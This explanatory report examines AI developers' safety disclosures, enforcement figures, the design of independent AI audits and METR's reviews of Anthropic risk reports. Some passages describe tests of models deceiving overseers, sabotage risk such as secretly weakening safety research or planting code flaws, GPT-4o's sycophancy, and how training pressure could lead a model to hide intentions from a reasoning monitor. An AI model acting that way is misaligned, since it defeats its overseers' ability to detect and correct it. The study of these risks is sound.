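This test is one of the better parts of the hub because it compares Claude with other companies' models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, built it with the British and American government testing institutes and several developers. Anthropic ran the Claude models without their extra safeguards, while rival models may have had theirs on, so the setup did not favour Claude in that respect. But some comparisons are incomplete. The chart in the Haiku 5.5 entry includes three Chinese models that were not tested on operating a computer through its screen, the part where Haiku 5.5 was weakest.

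The system cards give a fuller history, but their tests change too. In July 2026, Anthropic's tests for Opus 5 introduced a new set of long conversations about elections. The card for Claude Mythos Preview added a category on illegal drugs, split self-harm and eating disorders into separate tests, and merged two tests on child abuse, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card. Such changes can move a model's average score even if its behaviour stays the same. For example, a model that scores 99% in three equally weighted categories drops to 97.5% overall if it scores 93% in a new fourth category with the same weight.

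The hub also shows signs of hurried editing. Its model page is dated 2 October 2026 but includes Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 7 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. The Sonnet 5 entry attributes its results to the "Claude 4.8 system card". The 5.5 entries leave out some basic facts that the Opus 5 entry still gives, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date.

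### Banned accounts and reports of abuse

The hub's enforcement page has an advantage over the model summaries because it reports the same few quantities every six months. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gave the first figures, for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, 2026) continued the series.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, share of appeals |
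|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Abuse may have increased, but Anthropic may also have gained users, improved its detection or started banning people for other reasons. In August 2025 the page described enforcement against people who broke the Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses. The July 2026 version also mentions the terms of service and the policy on which countries may use Claude. If the total now includes millions of people who signed up from unsupported countries, it is a poor measure of dangerous use. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason or give the number of active accounts, so readers can't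 calculate a rate.

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled at the same time. This could mean that Anthropic was banning more people by mistake or that it had become more willing to reverse its decisions. Successful appeals give only a minimum count of mistaken bans, because most banned users never appeal.

Anthropic made 15,079 reports about child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. It made 12,614 of them after *hash matching*, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A classifier for new images led to 2,018 more, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. These three figures add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total, and the page doesn't explain the difference. There may well be an innocent explanation, but outsiders can check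 little else about these numbers besides whether they add up.

### Progress on voluntary commitments

Anthropic's *Executive Summary* (2026) lists the company's work by subject and notes which voluntary agreement each part relates to. The agreements include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies.

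Some of the entries are specific enough to check. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its safety commitments. The company also promises a risk report every three to six months, open to review by outside parties.

Much of the rest of Anthropic's page is less definite. Anthropic lists risk-assessment methods it "may employ", which does not commit it to using any of them on a given model. It says it has explored technology for marking AI-generated content and is preparing to comply with the law, but leaves readers to infer that the measure is not yet in place. The page also describes a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and discounts for charities, which may be admirable but have little to do with whether Claude is safe.

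The page's main weakness is that Anthropic describes its activities without assessing whether they fulfill its commitments. For each commitment, a useful progress report would state what the company promised, by when, and whether it has done it. Readers have to find the text of each agreement and make the comparison themselves.

### Late and missing reports at other companies

Most other developers publish a separate document for each model and have no hub of scores. In 2025, several of these documents came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, Tulsee Doshi, a product head for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. This is a weak defence, because the public was already using the model. In August 2025,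 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google often named a test in its card for Gemini 3 Pro and said it had learned a lot, but withheld the result. He found that Anthropic did the same several times in its 150-page card for Opus 4.5, though he thought that card far better overall.

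xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said soon after the launch that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but for those six weeks nobody outside could see the results. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly, which was unusual among competitors.

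The Chinese developer DeepSeek took even longer. It released its R1 model in January 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety evaluation until September, eight months after people had begun downloading the model. The evaluation appeared in the supplement to a paper in *Nature*, which, unlike most system cards, was peer reviewed.

A report can also be prompt but contain little information. Meta published a model card with Llama 4 in April 2025. The card listed weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as areas of special concern and described how Meta had tested for them, but gave no scores.

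Microsoft and Amazon report more at the level of the company or the product. Microsoft has published an annual Responsible AI Transparency Report since 2024, which mainly describes how it governs AI. The report is more useful to a customer assessing Microsoft as a supplier than to one comparing two models. Amazon publishes "service cards" on the intended uses and limits of its AI products. In 2025 it also published an evaluation of its Nova Premier model for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and concluded that the model was safe to release.

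### A common questionnaire

These reports are hard to compare partly because their formats differ, and the G7 has tried to reduce those differences. Its Hiroshima process produced the code of conduct that Anthropic cites, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Participants in the first round included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

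Because companies answer the same questionnaire, it is easier to notice when one avoids a question. But the answers are written descriptions of the organisation, so two companies can both truthfully report that they test for dangerous capabilities even if one spends a week on it and the other spends six months. The questionnaire can therefore complement a table of scores but not replace it.

### How outside scorers rate the disclosure

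*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator measures whether a company discloses a particular fact, for example about its training data, its computing power or how people use its model. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

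Part of the fall occurred because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM sells to cautious corporate customers and may gain more from openness than a developer of consumer chatbots would. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with a dangerous model could still get full marks if it reported the danger clearly.

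The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts reviewed evidence on eight companies and gave them letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were in the D range. Experts' grades involve more judgement than a checklist, and the institute has strong views about AI. The panel also had to rely largely on what companies published or chose to tell it, so a careful but secretive company would do badly.

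*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compares what developers report with what outsiders find, which neither index does. It draws on 186 reports that developers issued with their models, 183 evaluations from after release, and interviews with developers. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. But they could say little about where training data came from or what a model cost to build, because only the developer has that information. The developers interviewed said that such disclosures tend to get low priority unless they help to sell the product or the law requires them.

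The table sets out each developer's main publications. Entries for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic describe their practice in 2025.

| Developer | Where it reports | Contents and outside involvement | Timing and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Evaluations Hub; system cards on its Deployment safety site | Scores on OpenAI's own tests; cards include results from commissioned testers | Hub's current status unclear; cards come with models, some with later addenda |
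| Anthropic | Transparency Hub; system cards | Selected tests by model, enforcement figures and commitments; outside testers include METR | New entries with new models; enforcement figures every six months |
| Google DeepMind | Model cards and technical reports | Test results, some withheld | Gemini 2.5 Pro card about three weeks late |
| xAI | Model cards | Results of xAI's own safety tests | Grok 4 card about six weeks late |
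| Meta | Model cards | Severe-risk testing described without scores for Llama 4 | With the model |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Transparency Report | Mainly company-wide governance | Yearly |
| Amazon | Service cards; Nova Premier risk evaluation | Uses and limits of products; severe-risk tests | By product or model |
| DeepSeek | Research papers | Safety evaluation of R1 in a peer-reviewed paper | Eight months after release |

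## What makes an audit independent and how much assurance it gives

Many of these self-reports quote outside testers, which can make them look audited. Besides an outsider's involvement, an audit needs criteria set in advance, a scope that covers the risk, access to confidential material, freedom for the auditor to choose methods, independence from the company, and a published conclusion that states its limits. Outside work on AI usually meets only some of these requirements.

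### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without defined criteria, an auditor cannot fail a developer. If a developer's policy promises "strong safeguards" for dangerous models but nobody has defined "strong", the auditor can only confirm that some safeguards exist. The criteria also have to come before the results, because a company that has just scored 96% can easily set the pass mark at 95%. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as some scientists do before an experiment.

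AI auditing has no generally accepted set of detailed criteria, and companies' own policies often describe their safeguards vaguely. The law doesn't yet supply those criteria. Illinois will require audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* urges other states to go further and define an adequate safety framework. Without such a definition, an auditor may certify that a company faithfully followed a poor policy.

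If the scope is too narrow, an audit can be right about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor might test a developer's main chatbot and correctly find it well controlled. That finding would remain correct for the chatbot as tested even if the company's engineers used an internal version with the filters off, the company loosened a filter on the public version a week later, a user split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces across several chats, and a thief copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran it without safeguards.

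Access determines which of these problems an auditor can notice. With *black-box* access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its reasoning traces, and *white-box* access adds the weights and all the internal activity. Auditors also need material from outside the model, including training data, logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. An auditor with only black-box access can measure how a model behaves but can't discover that the company ran another test and withheld the result. Even black-box access can be poor. Evaluators have been allowed very few prompts, and developers have updated models halfway through an evaluation. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

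An auditor who has to use the company's own tests will miss the same problems those tests miss. For example, an outsider who re-ran OpenAI's pre-release tests on the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have missed the sycophancy too. Auditors also need to keep their own tests from the company, which may otherwise train its next model on them. As a precaution, they can put distinctive text in the test files and check later whether a model has learned it.

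Independence matters because people with excellent access may not feel free to raise the problems they find. The American aviation regulator relied on Boeing employees to certify parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Finally, the audit's conclusion has to reach the people who will rely on it. Brundage and colleagues want the company's board to receive the full report and the public to receive a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Without that statement, a company could publish only the reassuring parts of a critical report. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the record should include its objections and the auditor's response. The report should also disclose what the auditor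 did not examine and why, which helps keep readers from expecting too much. In finance, many people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise only "reasonable assurance".

### Four jobs that people call audits

An evaluator can test a model, review the developer's argument that a risk is acceptable, assess the developer as a whole, or check whether it complied with a policy. These tasks require different evidence and support different conclusions.

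Model testing is the most common form of outside assessment. OpenAI reported in November 2025 that outside teams had tested GPT-5's ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity could try versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to invent biological scenarios, work through them with a version that refuses nothing, and score how much the model would help a novice. Such tests can reveal a model's abilities, but they don't establish how the company will respond to the results.

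OpenAI had outside assessors review its risk argument for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To find out whether a criminal could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, the company tried to do so itself. Few outsiders have the computing power and skills to repeat that work, so OpenAI instead gave the assessors its methods and results. Over several weeks, they recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others.

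This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, and the changes are evidence that the reviewers had some influence. A reviewer can find a gap in the reasoning or a badly designed experiment, but unless they repeat the experiments, they have to trust that the company ran them as described and handed over all the results that mattered.

An audit of a whole company examines its internal models, computing hardware, security and decisions as well as its products. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the case for making the organisation the main subject of an audit. Such auditing has hardly begun. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture.

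To check compliance, an auditor compares what a company did with what a policy called for. If the policy requires a signed risk assessment before every release, the auditor checks the signatures and dates in the release records. Some leading developers already hire conventional auditors to do this for ordinary computer security. Outsiders have paid much less attention to problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights.

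OpenAI's account covers model testing and reviews of its methods. It doesn't describe an outside examination of the whole company, or of whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI accurately calls this work "third party assessments", which are not the same as an audit.

The contract terms that OpenAI published alongside the account give another reason for caution. OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpted clause requires its written approval before any publication and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. The clause also treats results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. Several assessors have published reports under these arrangements, so OpenAI does give approval, but outsiders can't know whether it has ever withheld approval or whether an assessor softened a finding to obtain it.

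OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, because testers may learn trade secrets or ways around safeguards that would be dangerous to publish. A narrower clause could let the company remove those details while leaving testers free to publish their conclusions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Genuine audits vary in thoroughness. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A higher level means stronger evidence but doesn't imply a safer company, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

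The table sets out the levels and adds a safety evaluation hub for comparison. The costs are the paper's loose estimates.

| Examination | What the outsider sees | What the outsider takes on trust | What the result can support | Feasibility and cost as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation hub | The published scores | Everything behind the scores | The developer reported these results | In use; no audit fee |
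| AAL-1, limited assurance | One system, through an API, for a few weeks or months; some internal documents and interviews | The company's statements | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system | Feasible; $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several systems over months; part of their internal workings; logs, decision records and staff | That samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | In the areas examined, the company did what it said | Expected in early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
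| AAL-3, high assurance | All models, training data and decisions, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no major hidden training run | Possibly early 2027; up to several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous checks of hardware and records; surprise inspections | That no completely new method of evasion exists | The company is complying even if it is determined to cheat | Possibly late 2027; up to several million dollars a year |

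At AAL-1, the auditor can test several versions of a system, switch off some of its safety filters and read its reasoning. This access is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out. The auditor might typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor might still miss an ability that takes more skill to bring out, and would probably not notice deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit. They include it as a starting point, and list METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples.

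AAL-2 requires the auditor to rely mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. The auditor can then catch careless work and selective reporting of favourable results.

The assurance an audit gives depends heavily on how many decisions the auditor examines and who picks them. Suppose a company made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped a required safety check in 4 of them. If the auditor examines 10 decisions at random, the chance of missing all 4 is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%. Examining 20 cuts that chance to about 5%. But if the company picks the decisions, it can keep all 4 out of a sample as large as 36.

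At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. One of the main tools is *compute accounting*, which tracks how a company uses its chips. For example, a developer with 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the company's records account for only 200 million, the missing 16 million could run 10,000 chips for about 67 days. The gap might come from idle machines or bad records, but it could also come from training an undisclosed model.

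AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a powerful organisation is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, where neither government would trust the other's claims. Several teams would inspect facilities at short notice. Special hardware and tamper-evident records would make evidence hard to fake, but much of this technology isn't ready.

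Brundage and colleagues assumed new investment when they estimated dates for AAL-2 to AAL-4, so the dates are weak evidence of what auditors can do now. The expected date for AAL-2 has passed, but that doesn't show that anyone has completed an AAL-2 audit. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the leading edge and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the time, they described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

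A self-published hub falls below AAL-1, however honest and detailed it is, because no outsider has examined the evidence. If a hub quotes an outside test, that result may deserve AAL-1 confidence, but the rest of the page doesn't. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to financial statements, which a company prepares and an auditor then checks, and the comparison also suits a hub.

### Who pays the auditor?

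Companies that hire their own auditors can replace them, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers, and because of the consulting, it was also auditing work it had helped to design.

AI evaluators rely mostly on a mixture of donations and payments from developers. Even if payment never depends on the findings, as at OpenAI, an assessor may still worry about getting the next contract. Refusing payment doesn't fully remove the dependence on developers, because even an unpaid evaluator such as METR needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models. Charging also has a benefit. FAR.AI, a non-profit evaluator, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it bills developers to avoid subsidising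 private companies, and that it has strict safeguards for its independence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants chose and paid the auditors.

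Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

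The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into 233 that would use a new system and 240 that would keep the old one. The new system made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
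- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, where auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

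Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Many auditors seem to have made up a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because plants expected the regulator to find out about excess pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement.

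Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to than at the plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that letting plants hire their own auditors caused the false reports, and that replacing bad auditors with good ones would not have been enough.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. Higher pay alone would leave plants free to bribe auditors. Checks alone would still let an auditor win business through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

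There are good reasons not to expect the same effect in AI. The old system in Gujarat was so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. The state also had dozens of audit firms to assign, and a second engineer could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare them with a legal limit. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and they often have to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, a question with no agreed answer. A second team with the same access could repeat an AI audit, but if both teams agree, they may be making the same mistake.

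Still, the basic lesson probably applies to AI companies, because they choose their evaluators and have a lot to lose from a bad report. Gujarat's regulator found the state's results convincing and adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither plants nor officials have any say in who audits whom. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports that plants now pay a fixed cost.

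### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with a basic qualification and additional ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditors, but the experience in Gujarat suggests that it would do little by itself to keep auditors honest, since those who invented readings there were also certified.

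An overseer could help with that. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the government set up after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, redo some audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who performed badly, roughly as the engineers did in Gujarat. But it would not solve every problem, because the accounting board's inspectors keep finding audits that focus on procedure and risk missing larger problems.

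*Cooling-off periods* would make people wait before moving between an AI company and a firm that audits it. Lead auditors could not own shares in the AI company they audit. These rules are harder to apply in AI than in accounting, because many experts used to work for the leading developers and still own shares they can't easily sell. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

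They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI audit firm that earned all its fees equally from seven of the industry's biggest developers would get 14.3% from each, which exceeds the 10% limit. AI audit firms may therefore need a higher limit or other kinds of work.

Changing who pays would address the conflict of interest more directly. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as possible sources of payment. They don't choose between these because there is little evidence beyond studies such as the Gujarat one, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. AAL-3 depends on such a change because its rules forbid payment by the company under audit.

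Insurers are an attractive choice to pay for audits because they have a financial reason to want accurate information. But they would probably care more about the ordinary losses they expect to cover than about a catastrophe too large for any policy. A regulator's fund would be closer to what worked in Gujarat, and it need not cost the industry more. If six developers each put $1 million into a fund that assigns six audits, they spend the same as if each had hired its own auditor for that amount, but none of them can reward a lenient auditor.

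### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

The estimated fees are modest for companies that raise billions of dollars, and the objection about cost is stronger for smaller developers. Even at a large company, though, engineers have to take time away from the next model to answer auditors' questions and prepare secure access for them. If only careful companies accept this burden, their less careful competitors gain an advantage, which is an argument for making audits universal or for starting with cheaper ones.

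Protecting company secrets is a more serious problem. A company's weights and training methods are worth stealing, and an evaluator that works for several competitors might carry ideas from one to another. Businesses handle similar risks during mergers by restricting sensitive files to a small team that is not involved in commercial decisions. AI auditors could use the same arrangement, and could also work at the company's offices or on its laptops. Some newer methods would let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one with OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Deep access still requires a good deal of trust in the auditor.

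The shortage of experts may be the hardest limit to remove quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. Developers can pay them far more than a non-profit can. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that Miles Brundage suggested "dream teams" of accountants, security testers, AI safety specialists and academics. Mixed teams would help, but each member could assume that somebody else had checked the difficult part. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole report and suggest that this person sign it. They cite evidence from finance that requiring a signature improves audits.

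Auditors also face a legal risk out of proportion to their fees. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the firm that wrote it, so a small evaluator might decline to audit the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. The protection would have to be narrow, or victims of an accident might be unable to sue either the developer or the auditor.

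### AVERI

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit devoted to these problems. AVERI launched publicly on 15 January 2026, the day it released the paper on assurance levels. According to Kahn, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years.

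AVERI researches audit standards and advocates for audits, but does not plan to become a large audit firm. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits to find out what works. AVERI also belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and its staff helped to write the forum's first standard, AEF-1, which covers issues such as conflicts of interest, limits on access and the evaluator's right to choose methods. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". A better standard would have to settle practical questions, such as when a company must let auditors see how it trained a model.

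AVERI takes no cash from the companies that develop the most advanced models but accepts API credits, which pay for using those models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits. No donor provides most of AVERI's money. This policy is reasonable because losing one company's credits would not close the institute, but it doesn't completely separate AVERI from the industry. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of AI developers, excluding executives.

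Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in auditing because it writes standards for insuring AI and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them. Two of its staff co-wrote the assurance-levels paper. AVERI's estimates of how much auditing the world needs therefore deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's claims about its own safety, though the donor's interest does not make the proposal wrong.

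Industry opposition has centred on compulsory audits. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, urged Illinois lawmakers in May 2026 to oppose the state's audit bill, according to the blog Anintent. The blog itself argues that the large accounting firms know how to run an audit and the specialist evaluators know how to test AI, but neither group can yet do both. This criticism also applies to AVERI's programme. Brundage shares part of this worry, warning that if demand grows too quickly, auditors may produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit.

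## What outside assessments of AI developers found in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, METR published a review of one of Anthropic's main safety arguments. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer as a "no", a mistake that no one could have spotted from the company's publications alone.

### A survey of sixteen employees

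Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the whole company, including models that it uses only internally, and has a section on automated research. If AI models could do the work of top research teams, technology might advance fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or AI might improve too quickly for people to keep control of it. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to automate such work.

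Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave this argument much support. On one set of small research projects, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the limit below which Anthropic would rule out that a model was as good as an entry-level researcher. On another set, the model did about as well as the tests could measure. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

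METR began its review on 6 March. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave a small team the survey questions, details of its follow-up on the answers, some internal monitoring results and an internal review of the report. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even 16 answers of this kind would not have shown that the chance was very low.

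Five of the 16 had not chosen that box at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, so these conversations could only make the overall result more reassuring. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change their mind, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

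One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them in the "none". The corrected result is 15 out of 15, with one answer missing, instead of 16 out of 16, which makes little difference to the statistics. The first round of answers is more revealing, since 31% of the staff declined to say that reaching the threshold was unlikely. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card but left it out of the summary in the risk report.

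METR had smaller complaints about the survey's wording. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help rule out a higher risk level, and it put the key question under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, because its own randomised trials had shown how hard it is for people to estimate AI's effect on their work.

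METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, was that AI could speed up research dangerously without doing all of it. Anthropic had argued that its model couldn't fully automate research. But if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose what to investigate, progress could become much faster, and the risk would still count as low under Anthropic's argument. METR also wanted a reason to believe Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

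METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. That is a reasonable basis for a judgement in May, but it would not have been available when Anthropic released the model in February, so it can't justify the release.

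The terms of the review let Anthropic redact sensitive material or veto publication, but it did neither. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only.

METR wrote two versions of its review. The first dealt with Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The second assumed that Anthropic would, as METR expected, correct the report to state that one employee had never directly answered and to describe the supposed improvements to the model's software as "modest", as the survey had. The review does not show whether Anthropic made these corrections. METR recommended reading the first version, but its main objections to the survey and the argument appear in both.

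A hub could not have revealed these problems, because they concerned how Anthropic asked its questions and counted the answers. If Anthropic had published the survey form and the original responses, anyone could have made most of METR's criticisms.

### The more favourable review of October 2025

METR had been more positive seven months earlier about Anthropic's assessment of *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by secretly weakening safety research or putting hidden flaws into code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of this kind, and judged the evidence in Anthropic's report good enough to support that conclusion.

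METR worked on the review from August to October 2025. It read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that METR had seen everything important about how the model worked. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but was able to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

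The checklist led to a significant correction. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No score on a hub could have shown this, because Anthropic did not know it until METR asked.

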